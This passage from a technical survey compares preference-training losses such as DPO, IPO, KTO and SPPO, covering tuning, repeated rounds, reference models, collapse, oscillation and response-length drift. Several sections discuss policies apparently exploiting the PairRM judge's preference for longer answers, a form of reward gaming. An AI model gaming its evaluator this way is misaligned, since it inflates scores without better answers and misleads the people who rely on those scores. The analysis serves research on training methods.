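IPO moves from last to first as the starting model improves. It leads by only 0.09 on the chat model, which is too small a difference to mean much on MT-Bench, but it trails by about 3 points on the pretrained model, which is far too large a gap to be noise. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO is the best method in all three scenarios, although in their own figures DPO scores higher than KTO after supervised fine-tuning, as does IPO on the chat model.

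DPO and IPO probably do badly on the pretrained model because neither loss ensures that the chosen response becomes more likely. A model that has not yet learned to answer in a chat needs that increase. CPO has a supervised term that directly makes the chosen response more likely, and KTO has a separate term for the chosen response's log-ratio. This explanation comes from the formulas, and Saeidi and colleagues did not test it.

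Preference training may need only a little supervised training beforehand. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on different fractions of UltraChat before preference training. With 10% of the data, about 21,000 conversations, every loss reached at least 95% of its full-data score. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did better than the other losses, though they did worse on a model with no supervised training.

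Saeidi and colleagues' fixed settings make their ranking of the losses less reliable. A β of 0.1 pulls DPO and IPO towards the reference model with different strengths. They used TRL without stating whether IPO summed or averaged the token log-probabilities, and at this β the two versions have very different targets. They also trained in batches of 8, so one pass through about 63,000 pairs took almost 7,900 updates, compared with about 480 in Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs. All four losses scored best with only 1,000 to 10,000 pairs, which suggests that the full runs were too long.

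### How much tuning, starting model and data explain

Tuning explains most of the gap between DPO and IPO. The best evidence comes from Mistral 7B, because Meng and colleagues and Gorbatovski and colleagues both fine-tuned it on UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 21.5% in Meng and colleagues' study and 23.1% in the later one, so the two setups were about equally favourable to SimPO. IPO's rate rose from 11.8% to 24.5%. The later study's starting model scored slightly lower, so a better starting model cannot explain IPO's gain.

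The Llama 8B comparison is less controlled because the later study used version 3.1 and its starting model scored 4.1 points higher. Even so, the gap between the best and worst of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO shrank from 9.8 points to 1.4. DPO rose from 18.2% to 26.8%, which is more than it had originally trailed SimPO by. ORPO gained the most, 16 points, but part of that gain came from changing its loss.

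The β ranges searched in the SimPO comparison probably put DPO at a disadvantage. The lowest value tried for DPO was 0.01, which is above the best values that the later search found for models of this size. SimPO's values of 2 and 2.5 correspond to 0.007 and 0.008 for 300-token responses, so its search covered lower values than DPO's did. Meng and colleagues found that a smaller β raised the win rate on Mistral-Base. If their IPO summed log-ratios, the IPO search was even further off, because its smallest β was ten times the later best value. But the best β depends on the starting model, and Meng and colleagues sometimes got better results with a larger β on Llama-3-Instruct.

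The starting model has a large effect on final scores but a smaller one on how the losses rank. DPO reached 18.2% from Llama-3-Base and 40.3% from Llama-3-Instruct, but the two starting models were already 20 points apart. DPO added 12 points to Base and 14 to Instruct, and it scored higher than IPO in both cases. The only large change in ranking that noise cannot explain occurred in Saeidi and colleagues' experiment, with a pretrained model that had no supervised training.

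None of these experiments isolates how the data affects the gaps between losses. The Instruct runs in the SimPO comparison used pairs drawn from the model's own responses, but they also started from different models. Meng and colleagues report that results improved substantially when a stronger preference model, ArmoRM, labelled the same kind of pairs. With those labels, SimPO raised Gemma 2 9B's chat model from 51.1% to 72.4%, a larger gain than any in their main comparison.

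Part of KTO's deficit may be due to the loss itself. In the SimPO comparison, KTO trailed DPO by 2.0 to 7.2 points on length-controlled win rate, and it is closer to the pointwise losses, which stayed behind on Llama 3.1 8B after careful tuning. But Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO, and Meng and colleagues tried only three values of β for it, with a different optimiser from the one in the original KTO experiments.

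## What repeated rounds do to each objective in theory

Repeated rounds can turn a mild preference into something the model does almost every time. The risk is greatest when each round uses the latest policy as its reference model, because nothing pulls the policy back towards the original model. Keeping the original model as the reference limits the change, although the policy can still swing back and forth if preferences form a cycle.

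### Which model generates the pairs and which is the reference

A developer who runs several rounds chooses which model generates the new pairs and which model serves as the reference. The pairs can come from the current policy, a fixed source or a mix of the two. The reference can be fixed as the original model or refreshed each round to the policy from the end of the previous round. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) describes the refreshed reference as the standard setting for iterated DPO.

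The source of the pairs matters because IPO rewards a response for its average chance of beating the responses in the data. Suppose response A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time. If all three are equally common, B's average is 63% and A's is 53%, so IPO favours B even though A beats both others. If the pairs come from a policy that rarely writes C, A has the higher average. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed source of responses makes IPO rank a response that beats every other first for every set of preferences. More rounds can correct the ranking in this example, where A overtakes B in the fourth round at β = 0.1 with pairs from the current policy and a refreshed reference.

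DPO's optimum depends on the source of the preference pairs, unless the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If they do, and the reference is fixed, a second round of DPO doesn't change the optimum in theory. In practice it can still help, because stored pairs cover few of the responses that the current policy generates.

The margin measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so every margin returns to zero when the current policy becomes the reference. For a pair that one response always wins, IPO at β = 0.1 then trains toward the full target margin of 5 again. Three rounds that each reach this target multiply the odds of the winning response over the losing one by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, compared with e⁵, or about 148, under a fixed reference. DPO has no target margin, but its gradient with respect to the margin, which shrinks as the margin grows, returns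 to its initial size each round.

### A short and a long response over three rounds

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one of 200 tokens and one of 400. The original model generates each response half the time, and a preference model favours the long one 60% of the time. In each round, the current policy generates the pairs, and training with β = 0.1 reaches the optimum.

Under IPO, the long response's average chance of winning is always 0.1 higher than the short one's, whatever mix of responses the policy generates. The optimal margin is therefore 0.1/β, which is 1 at β = 0.1. This is below the single-pair target of 5 because 40% of the labels favor the short response. Under DPO, the optimal margin is log(0.6/0.4)/β, or 4.05. Under both objectives, the optimal margin is added again every round if the reference is refreshed, but only once if the reference is fixed.

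| Probability of the long response | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, fixed reference | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| IPO, refreshed reference | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| DPO, fixed reference | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DPO, refreshed reference | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.9997 | 0.999995 |

Under IPO with a refreshed reference, the average response grows from 300 tokens to 346, 376 and then 391. With a fixed reference, it rises to 346 and stays there. The preference model is the same throughout, and its preference for the long response never rises above 60%.

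The KL penalty does not prevent this, because it penalizes only the change within each round. The KL divergences of the three refreshed IPO rounds are 0.11, 0.07 and 0.03, but the final policy's divergence from the original model is 0.50. Refreshing the reference in effect lowers β, and the three rounds end exactly where a single round with β = 0.033 would have ended.

The table compares DPO and IPO at the same β, but an equal β does not mean equal tuning, so the table does not show that DPO lengthens responses more than IPO. At β = 0.41, DPO gives the same probabilities as IPO at β = 0.1 in every round. The example illustrates the mechanism, but unlike the example, real training usually stops well before the optimum and can produce responses longer than any in the pairs.

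### Partly refreshed references

Chen, He and colleagues analyse a general rule that covers everything between a fixed and a refreshed reference. In their notation, α runs from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a fully refreshed one, and λ is the share of sampled responses that come from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. (These symbols are unrelated to the α and λ in the length corrections.) Their β is the inverse of the usual one, so the formulas below have 1/β where theirs have β. One round of IPO, trained to its optimum, gives

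π_next(y) ∝ π_now(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(g(y)/β)

Here π_ref is the original model, and g(y) is the chance that y beats a response from that round's mix of sources. If the policy settles, it settles where a fixed reference with β(1 − α) in place of β would have put it. The short-and-long example shows how quickly this approaches certainty:

| α | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
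| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1 |

Over three rounds, α = 0.9 is hard to distinguish from a full refresh. The difference matters only over many rounds, and even then the policy generates the short response about once in 22,000 samples.

Fu and Xue try another compromise, in which the reference for each round is a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far, with weights learned from preference pairs. They ran three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B at β = 0.1, with 10% of the labels deliberately reversed. With an ordinary refreshed reference, performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. With the averaged reference, the final model's answers beat the starting model's 68.4% of the time, compared with 63.0% when the learned weights collapsed onto a single past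 policy. This suggests that spreading the reference over several rounds can help when labels are noisy, though the experiment used only one small model and one judge, GPT-4.1-nano.

### Collapse onto one response

Chen, He and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if the responses can be ranked so that a wider gap in rank never means a weaker preference. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. Bradley-Terry preferences always meet this condition, so the condition holds for any pipeline that labels pairs by giving each response a single score.

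For strongly transitive preferences with no ties in the ranking, a policy trained with a fully refreshed reference provably ends up giving all its probability to the top-ranked response. With a partly refreshed reference (α below 1), every response keeps some probability, but the policy gets closer to collapse as β(1 − α) shrinks. A preference model that scores longer answers slightly higher, other things being equal, can therefore produce a large drift in length over enough rounds.

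Chen, He and colleagues also name heavier sampling from the current policy as a cause of collapse, but their evidence for this is weaker. In the short-and-long example, λ has no effect because the long response leads by 0.1 against any mix of opponents. The bound in their IPO theorem contains λ only because a step in the proof multiplies the whole preference term by it, whereas in the update rule λ applies only to the current policy's share of the samples. In their simulations, a higher λ slightly increased the final spread of probability over responses. They do prove that sampling more of the top-ranked responses can sharpen the policy in a single round, but only under a further condition on the preferences.

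### Oscillation when preferences form a cycle

Preferences can also form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This can happen when raters weigh different qualities in different comparisons. A preference model that compares two responses directly can produce a cycle, unlike one that gives each response a single score.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The original model writes all three equally often, and β is 0.1. The policy starts out slightly favouring A, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for A, B and C. After three IPO rounds with a refreshed reference and pairs from the current policy, the probabilities are 0.33, 0.25 and 0.42. C is now the most likely response because it usually beats A, which was the most likely at the start. As C becomes more common, B gains. With a fixed reference, the same three rounds give 0.33, 0.34 and 0.32,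 and the policy is approaching equal probabilities.

For a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability ½ + a, Chen, He and colleagues prove that IPO oscillates if

α² + a²λ² / (3β²) > 1

The left side is the square of the factor by which each round multiplies a small departure from equal shares. In the example, a is 0.1 and λ is 1, so the second term is 0.33. Departures shrink to 58% of their size each round with a fixed reference, but grow by 15% with a refreshed one. With the refreshed reference, the policy takes about 12 rounds to complete the cycle, so three rounds cover a quarter of it, which a developer could easily mistake for steady progress.

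A fully refreshed reference always meets the condition if any of the pairs come from the current policy. A fixed reference can also meet it when β is small. For the 60% cycle with all pairs from the current policy, IPO with a fixed reference oscillates when β is below 0.058.

They also prove that the policy converges from any starting point, for any preferences, if

α + λ‖A‖ / (2β) < 1

where A is the table of preference probabilities with ½ subtracted from each entry, and ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. For the 60% cycle ‖A‖ is 0.17, so a fixed reference at β = 0.1 gives 0.87 and the policy must converge. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is cautious. With four responses, the worst possible preferences and all pairs from the current policy, it requires β above about 0.6 even when the reference is fixed. The worst case gets stricter as the number of responses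 grows, so it gives little guidance for a language model, which can write an enormous number of them.

### The same results for DPO

Chen, He and colleagues find the same kinds of behaviour under DPO. For strongly transitive preferences, a fully refreshed reference again leads to complete collapse. For the cycle, the oscillation condition becomes

α² + 16a²λ² / (3β²) ≥ 1

This is IPO's condition with β divided by four. The factor comes from the logit, which is four times as steep as the probability near 50%. The single-round formulas predict the same fourfold difference between the best β values. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, the 60% cycle therefore settles under IPO but oscillates under DPO. Near equal shares, DPO at β = 0.4 behaves like IPO at β = 0.1.

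Their convergence guarantee requires a much larger β for DPO than for IPO. With four responses, a fixed reference, a uniform fixed source and half the samples from the current policy, IPO is guaranteed to converge if β is above about 0.3, while the DPO theorem requires β above 128, a value no one uses in training. The gap between the guarantees probably comes from loose steps in the DPO proof, because the oscillation thresholds differ by only a factor of four.

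### Simulations on HelpSteer scores

Chen, He and colleagues tested the theory on preferences built from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four responses each. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in scores into a win probability, so a one-point lead became a 73% chance of winning. This gave 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, and they discarded the rest.

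Each case ran for 3,000 rounds from a uniform policy. In the cyclic cases, IPO's oscillations became stronger on average as α rose or β fell. In one of them, the policy kept oscillating with α as low as 0.45 when β was 0.0625 and half the samples came from the current policy. In the strongly transitive cases, a higher α or a lower β concentrated the policy on fewer responses, in many settings almost entirely on one. DPO behaved the same way, except that α had little effect on how strongly it oscillated. The main patterns held when each win probability was estimated from only five simulated votes.

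The simulations confirm that the formulas hold beyond the simplest cases, but they involve no language model. Each of the four responses has its own adjustable probability, no new response can appear, and every round reaches its exact optimum. The cycles come from picking a different quality for each pair, so the 118 cases don't measure how often real raters disagree in this way. Verbosity is one of the five qualities, but the results don't separate its effect from the effects of the other four.

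The assumption that each round reaches its exact optimum matters most when applying the conditions to real training. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best β for IPO was 0.001, and at that value a 60% cycle exceeds the oscillation threshold by a factor of more than 3,000. One epoch of training moves the policy only part of the way to such a distant optimum. The conditions therefore show which settings push towards instability, but not the point at which a real run becomes unstable.

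### Online IPO as a game

Two years earlier, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reached a more favourable result about IPO on self-generated pairs. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) studied online IPO, in which the current policy generates new pairs for every training step, a preference model labels them, and the reference stays fixed. The paper proved that online IPO optimises towards a Nash equilibrium of the preference model.

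The equilibrium is that of a game in which two players each choose a policy. A player's payoff is the probability that its response beats the opponent's under the preference model, minus β times the KL divergence of its own policy from the reference, plus β times the KL divergence of the opponent's policy from the reference. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can increase its payoff by changing only its own policy.

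The proof starts from IPO's closed-form optimum for a fixed source of pairs. Online IPO replaces the fixed source with the policy itself, but each training step still treats the sampled responses as given data. Training can therefore stop only at a policy that is the optimum for its own samples:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats a response from π) / β)

The same formula gives a player's best reply to an opponent who plays π. A policy that satisfies it is the best reply to itself, so when both players use that policy, neither gains by changing. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average online IPO update points in the same direction as the self-play update, in which a policy learns to beat a frozen copy of itself.

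In the short-and-long example, the equilibrium policy writes the long response 73% of the time. This equilibrium depends entirely on the preference model's judgments, including any bias towards length.

Online DPO generally doesn't stop at the equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, with only two responses, it does so only if raters are evenly split. Their proof compares the two losses at the same β, and a larger β for DPO removes the mismatch in the example (0.98 versus 0.73). If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, online DPO can stop at the same policy as reinforcement learning on the true reward.

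### Nash-MD and IPO-MD

Nash-MD is an earlier reinforcement learning method for finding such equilibria. It compares the policy's response with one from a mixture of the policy and the reference, proportional to π^(1−c) · π_ref^c, and updates only the policy's own response. IPO-MD, which Calandriello and colleagues introduce, draws both responses from this mixture and trains on them with the IPO loss, so every comparison updates the probabilities of both. With c = 0 it is online IPO, and with c = 1 all the responses come from the reference. (The paper calls this weight β, and the pull towards the reference τ.)

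IPO-MD and Nash-MD stop at the same policies if they use the same c and the same pull towards the reference, β. At that point, the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with a stronger pull, β/(1 − c). At c = 0.125, the value that worked best for both methods, the pull is 14% stronger. Sampling whole responses from the mixture is not feasible, so the researchers approximated it by combining the two models' scores for each next token.

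### The summarisation experiment

Calandriello and colleagues compared six online methods on summarising news articles. The policy had 770 million parameters, and the preference model had 3 billion and was trained on 92,820 summary comparisons. For IPO, DPO and SLiC, which here used log-ratios, they tried five values of β from 0.1 to 10 and kept the best checkpoint from up to 30,000 steps. They then ran each method with three random seeds and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, judge every pair of runs on 2,000 articles.

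| Opponent | Win rate of online IPO | Win rate of IPO-MD |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Nash-MD | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 79.1% | 77.8% |

Online IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, well within the variation between runs. Its lead over DPO is more convincing, since the standard deviation across comparisons was 3.8 points and the researchers tuned β for both. DPO's best β was 5 and IPO's was 1, close to the fourfold difference that the formulas predict. SLiC's best β was 10, the largest they tried, so a wider search might have improved its results. Reinforcement learning was at a disadvantage because the researchers chose the other methods' checkpoints by how well they performed against it.

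The results give only weak support to Calandriello and colleagues' suggestion that IPO and IPO-MD won because they are closer to the equilibrium. Nash-MD is designed to approach the same kind of equilibrium, yet it won only 48% of comparisons with DPO. The judge was also a different model from the one that defines the game. The way IPO learns from both responses in a pair may better explain its lead. The comparison does not control for summary length, so a preference for longer or shorter summaries could account for part of the gap.

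### Why the equilibrium does not guarantee stability

When the reference is fixed and all pairs come from the current policy, Chen, He and colleagues' update rule has the same stopping point that Calandriello and colleagues identify. The instability results concern whether repeated rounds ever reach that point, which the equilibrium proof does not address.

Whether the policy settles over repeated rounds depends on how far each round moves it. A pipeline that trains each round to its optimum moves the policy all the way to the best reply to the previous policy. For the 60% cycle with a fixed reference at β = 0.05, this overshoots the equilibrium, and deviations from it grow by 15% per round. If each round goes only halfway, measured in log-probabilities, the deviations shrink to 76% of their size each round and the policy settles. Online IPO takes thousands of small steps and samples new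 responses at each one, so it is less likely to overshoot.

Going halfway is the same as using α = 0.5 and doubling β to 0.1. A partly refreshed reference can therefore make training more stable without changing where it ends, as long as β rises to keep β(1 − α) the same. Chen, He and colleagues recommend a lower α for stability. This is right if β stays fixed, but it also moves the final policy closer to the original model.

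Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, also reduce overshooting. Each update takes a trial step, compares responses against the trial policy, and uses the result to update the original policy. They prove that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with a fixed reference, and that noisy updates add an error without slowing convergence. The method uses gradients of an online version of the IPO loss.

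Several other methods guarantee only that the average of all the policies so far approaches an equilibrium. If the policy cycles, that average can be close to an equilibrium even when no single round's policy is. Using the average would mean storing and running every past model, which Zhou and colleagues consider impractical for language models. For example, INPO, an iterated method whose squared loss has a finite target like IPO's, returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds, according to *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026). Zhou and colleagues also list a guarantee for INPO's last policy, but note that it relies on an unverified assumption that the policy always stays close to the reference.

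Fully refreshing the reference each round changes the game, because nothing keeps the policy close to the original model over repeated rounds. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium is to write that response every time. In the short-and-long example, a policy that always writes the long response has therefore both collapsed and reached the equilibrium.

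## Three rounds of DPO and of IPO from the same 7B model

In 2024, Wu and colleagues compared three rounds of DPO and IPO with their own method, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), starting each run from the same 7B chat model. DPO and IPO each gained about 6.7 points of length-controlled win rate in the first round. DPO gained almost nothing after that, and IPO's length-controlled win rate fell in both later rounds. Both models' answers kept getting longer, and IPO's lengthened most.

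### The set-up

The starting model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which Meng and colleagues also used, under the name Mistral-Instruct. Wu and colleagues took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, but not its responses, and split them into three parts, one for each round.

In each round, the current policy generated five responses to every prompt, and the preference model PairRM selected the best and worst as the pair, as in Meng and colleagues' Instruct runs. The trained policy then became both the starting point and the reference model for the next round, so the KL penalty covered only the changes within a round, and changes could accumulate across rounds. The DPO and IPO runs differed from the SPPO run only in the loss.

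PairRM has about 0.4 billion parameters. It reads a prompt together with two responses and returns a score s for the first against the second. According to *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reused the set-up, the probability that the first response wins is σ(s), and a response's rank depends on its average score against all five samples. Because PairRM never scores a response on its own, its preferences can form cycles.

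Wu and colleagues used PairRM to label the training pairs and also chose hyperparameters by PairRM win rate, so a setting that exploited one of PairRM's quirks would have looked like a good one.

### The SPPO loss

SPPO trains on the chosen and the rejected response separately. For each of them the loss is

L = (ρ − (P̂ − ½)/β)²

Here ρ is the response's log-ratio against the previous round's policy, and P̂ is PairRM's estimate of the response's average chance of beating the round's five samples. The response should become more likely if P̂ is above one half and less likely if it is below.

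The formula comes from an ideal update that multiplies each response's probability by exp(P/β), where P is its chance of beating the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. IPO has the same ideal update if the reference is updated to the current policy and pairs are sampled at random from that policy. Taking logs leaves an unknown term, the log of the normaliser, which Wu and colleagues replace with ½/β, its value when all responses are equally good.

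SPPO and IPO treat close contests differently. Suppose β is 0.001, the value that Chen, Zhu and colleagues use. Suppose also that the best of five responses always beats the other four and the worst always loses. Counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win, P̂ is 0.9 for the best and 0.1 for the worst. The SPPO targets are +400 and −400, which implies a margin of 800. If the best response wins only 60% of its comparisons and the worst wins 40%, the P̂ values are 0.58 and 0.42, and the implied margin is 160. IPO's target margin is 500 in both cases because its loss uses only the preference label.

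IPO's derivation assumes that both responses are sampled at random and that the weaker one is sometimes labelled as chosen when the two are nearly tied. This experiment departed from the theory by always choosing the response PairRM ranked highest, so a near-tie affected the policy as much as a clear win.

SPPO also fixes a target for the chosen response itself, so the loss cannot reach zero while that response becomes less likely. This makes it a pointwise loss in Gorbatovski and colleagues' terms. They found that pointwise losses performed worse than pairwise ones on an 8B model after careful tuning, though they did not test SPPO.

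### Win rates and lengths by round

The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, with lengths in characters.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.11% | 14.72% | 1,676 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.81% | 20.44% | 1,723 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.23% | 24.46% | 2,028 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30% | 23.39% | 2,189 |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.78% | 20.77% | 1,693 |
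| IPO, round 2 | 21.08% | 23.38% | 2,660 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06% | 22.47% | 2,760 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79% | 23.51% | 1,855 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89% | 27.62% | 2,019 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53% | 31.02% | 2,163 |

The first round raised the raw win rate by about 6 points with both DPO and IPO, leaving the two nearly tied. Answers grew by only 3% with DPO and 1% with IPO, so longer answers account for almost none of either gain.

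The results for DPO and IPO diverged in the second round. IPO's answers got 57% longer, its raw win rate rose by 2.6 points, and its length-controlled win rate fell by 2.7 points. Both rates fell in the third round. DPO's answers got 18% longer in the second round and 8% longer in the third. Its length-controlled win rate barely changed in the second round and fell by 1.9 points in the third.

With 805 prompts, the sampling error on a win rate near 23% can reach about 1.5 points. DPO's small rise and fall could therefore be due to chance. IPO's total fall of 3.7 points is harder to explain by sampling error alone.

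Length does not explain SPPO's lead over DPO. After three rounds the two models' answers were almost equally long, at 2,163 and 2,189 characters, but SPPO led by 6.2 points on the length-controlled win rate and 7.6 on the raw win rate. DPO also did worse than the starting model on MT-Bench, scoring between 7.02 and 7.09 in the three rounds, compared with 7.51 for the starting model. SPPO rose from 7.21 to 7.59.

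### Why PairRM and GPT-4 disagree

Wu and colleagues used PairRM to compare the models with one another. It rated each round above the previous one for every method, and rated IPO above DPO. But in GPT-4's length-controlled evaluation, IPO's scores fell in later rounds and ended below DPO's. Wu and colleagues suspect that PairRM favors longer responses and that IPO exploited this.

He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a similar explanation for why responses grew longer in their own DPO runs from the same model. (Yuan and Gu also co-wrote the SPPO paper.) They write that PairRM is more likely to pick longer responses as winners, and that this effect accumulates as the model trains on its own output. They expect labels from GPT-4 or people to reduce this effect, at a much higher cost.

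This can only be part of the explanation for IPO. PairRM labelled the pairs for all three methods, but in the second round IPO's answers grew by 967 characters, DPO's by 305 and SPPO's by 164. IPO's loss, its settings or chance must have made the difference. PairRM also labelled the pairs in the first round, when IPO's answers hardly grew.

PairRM may not have processed the extra text. PromptLayer's catalogue entry for the model, *PairRM*, gives a limit of 412 tokens per response, or roughly 1,700 characters of English. If Wu and colleagues kept that limit, PairRM processed only about the first three-fifths of a typical third-round IPO answer. It could have scored a response that filled the limit above a short one because of its length, but extra length beyond the limit, such as 2,760 characters instead of 2,000, could not have affected the score directly. PairRM could still have given higher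 scores to detailed openings of the kind that tend to lead to long answers. The losses train on every token of a response, including any beyond the limit, so the end of a long answer can change without any check on its quality.

One result suggests that PairRM's preference for longer answers is limited. In Dubois and colleagues' AlpacaEval results, PairRM picked the best of 16 answers from Snorkel AI's DPO-trained Mistral model. Its picks averaged 28% longer than the baseline's answers, slightly less than the 34% for the model's ordinary answers.

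PairRM has another fault that could mislead repeated training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared its verdicts with the similarity of the two responses in meaning, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. Even when the responses were nearly identical, PairRM often gave one of them a win probability close to 0 or 1. Their method, S-SPPO, shrinks SPPO's targets for such pairs:

P̂_new = ½ + (1 − S) · (P̂ − ½)

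S is the similarity between the two responses, from 0 to 1. With S = 0.9, a 95% win probability becomes 54.5%. The method also adds a term that pushes the model's internal representations of the two responses apart. After three rounds on Mistral, S-SPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.84%, against SPPO's 28.53%, but its answers were longer, at 2,326 characters. Correcting overconfidence seems to improve quality but not stop responses from getting longer. DPO and IPO don't use PairRM's confidence, so they have no protection against arbitrary labels of this kind.

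IPO's result looks worse given that GPT-4 also tends to rate longer answers higher. IPO's answers grew by 63% between the first and third rounds, but its raw win rate rose by only 1.7 points. The longer answers were probably lower in quality in a way that affected GPT-4's ratings but not PairRM's.

### Tests of the length explanation

The easiest test of whether length explains PairRM's preference for later IPO rounds requires no new training. PairRM could compare first-round and third-round answers on all prompts, then only on prompts where the two answers are about equally long. If its preference for the third round disappears in the second comparison, length was the reason. Fitting AlpacaEval's length regression to PairRM's preferences would test the same thing using all the prompts. Cutting every answer to the same number of tokens would show whether PairRM prefers the openings of later-round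 answers.

A second check is to measure how much longer the chosen responses were than the rejected ones in each round's training pairs. If that gap was no larger for IPO than for DPO at the start of the second round, PairRM's labels cannot explain why IPO drifted three times as far. The cause would then be the loss or how far its settings moved the policy.

The strongest test would repeat the IPO run with the length preference removed from the labels, for example by choosing the best and worst responses from samples of similar length. If Wu and colleagues are right, answers should stay near 1,700 characters and the length-controlled win rate should stop falling. For DPO, *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a similar pattern on another 7B model, with answers held near 2,000 characters while the length-controlled win rate rose every round. Another run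 with unchanged labels but a larger β would show whether smaller steps alone prevent the jump.

### Changes on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Wu and colleagues also tested the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks with known answers. Five are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness, and the sixth, GSM8K, tests school mathematics. The benchmarks use no judge, so a judge's preference for long answers cannot affect the scores. Each cell gives the average score over all six, then the GSM8K score.

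| Method | Starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.7%, 41.9% | 65.6%, 40.3% | 65.4%, 40.0% | 64.5%, 32.3% |
| IPO | 65.7%, 41.9% | 66.5%, 43.8% | 64.7%, 39.2% | 64.7%, 37.5% |
| SPPO | 65.7%, 41.9% | 66.7%, 43.8% | 66.8%, 44.4% | 66.4%, 42.7% |

DPO's third-round fall came entirely from the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, which dropped by nearly 8 points. The other five benchmarks rose by half a point on average. He, Yuan and Gu saw something similar on MT-Bench. Over three rounds of DPO, their model's overall score fell from 7.64 to 7.43, but its average on the five topics outside mathematics, coding and reasoning started and ended at 9.14. The average on the other three topics must therefore have fallen from about 5.1 to 4.6.

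IPO's benchmark scores fell more broadly than DPO's, with five of the six dropping in the second round, when its answers suddenly lengthened. HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from 85.1% to 83.2%, which is too large a drop to be chance with about 10,000 questions. IPO seems to have changed the model a lot in that round, well beyond the length of its answers. Too large a training step would explain this at least as well as a bias peculiar to PairRM.

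### Other DPO runs from the same starting model

The DPO and IPO figures come from single runs on one base model, done by people proposing a rival method. Two other three-round DPO runs with nearly the same recipe got much better results.

Snorkel AI published its model before the SPPO experiment. It too used only UltraFeedback prompts, 20,000 a round, with five responses to each, PairRM ranking, and DPO on the top response against the bottom one. In a separate account, Snorkel AI illustrates the appeal of self-generated pairs with a model that happens to write "thank you". If the labeller approves, training reinforces the habit even though no example in the data taught it. Training can reinforce a habit of writing long responses in the same way.

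He, Yuan and Gu's run used the same starting model, prompts and preference model again.

| DPO run | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, round 3 | 22.30% | 23.39% | 2,189 |
| Snorkel AI, round 3 | 26.39% | 30.22% | 2,736 |
| He, Yuan and Gu, round 1 | 25.35% | 30.71% | 2,369 |
| He, Yuan and Gu, round 2 | 26.92% | 32.54% | 2,529 |
| He, Yuan and Gu, round 3 | 29.95% | 37.64% | 2,736 |

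After three rounds, the best and worst DPO runs differ by 7.7 points in length-controlled win rate. DPO and IPO differ by only 2.2 points in Wu and colleagues' experiment, so how a team runs DPO can matter more than which of the two losses it chooses. He, Yuan and Gu's final DPO model also has a higher length-controlled win rate than SPPO's, though its answers are 26% longer. Wu and colleagues' DPO baseline therefore probably performed well below what DPO can achieve in this set-up, and nobody has shown that their IPO baseline was any better tuned.

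The Snorkel model's results also show that long answers don't always score badly after the length correction. Its answers were about as long as the third-round IPO model's, but its length-controlled win rate was 6.3 points higher and its raw win rate was 7.8 points higher.

He, Yuan and Gu also show that length is directly tied to the DPO update. Their method extrapolates after each round, moving the model's weights further in the direction that training just moved them. Going 30% further after the first round, with no new data, raised average length from 2,369 to 2,640 characters, the raw win rate from 30.71% to 35.75% and the length-controlled win rate from 25.35% to 28.23%.

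Their search for the right amount of extrapolation shows roughly how noisy these scores are. As they raised it from 10% to 60% in steps of 10 points, the length-controlled win rate was 27.4%, 25.3%, 28.2%, 24.4%, 25.5% and 26.6%, with no clear trend. The 30% and 40% settings differ by 3.8 points, about as much as IPO lost over two whole rounds. The benchmark losses are therefore stronger evidence than the AlpacaEval scores that the second IPO round did damage.

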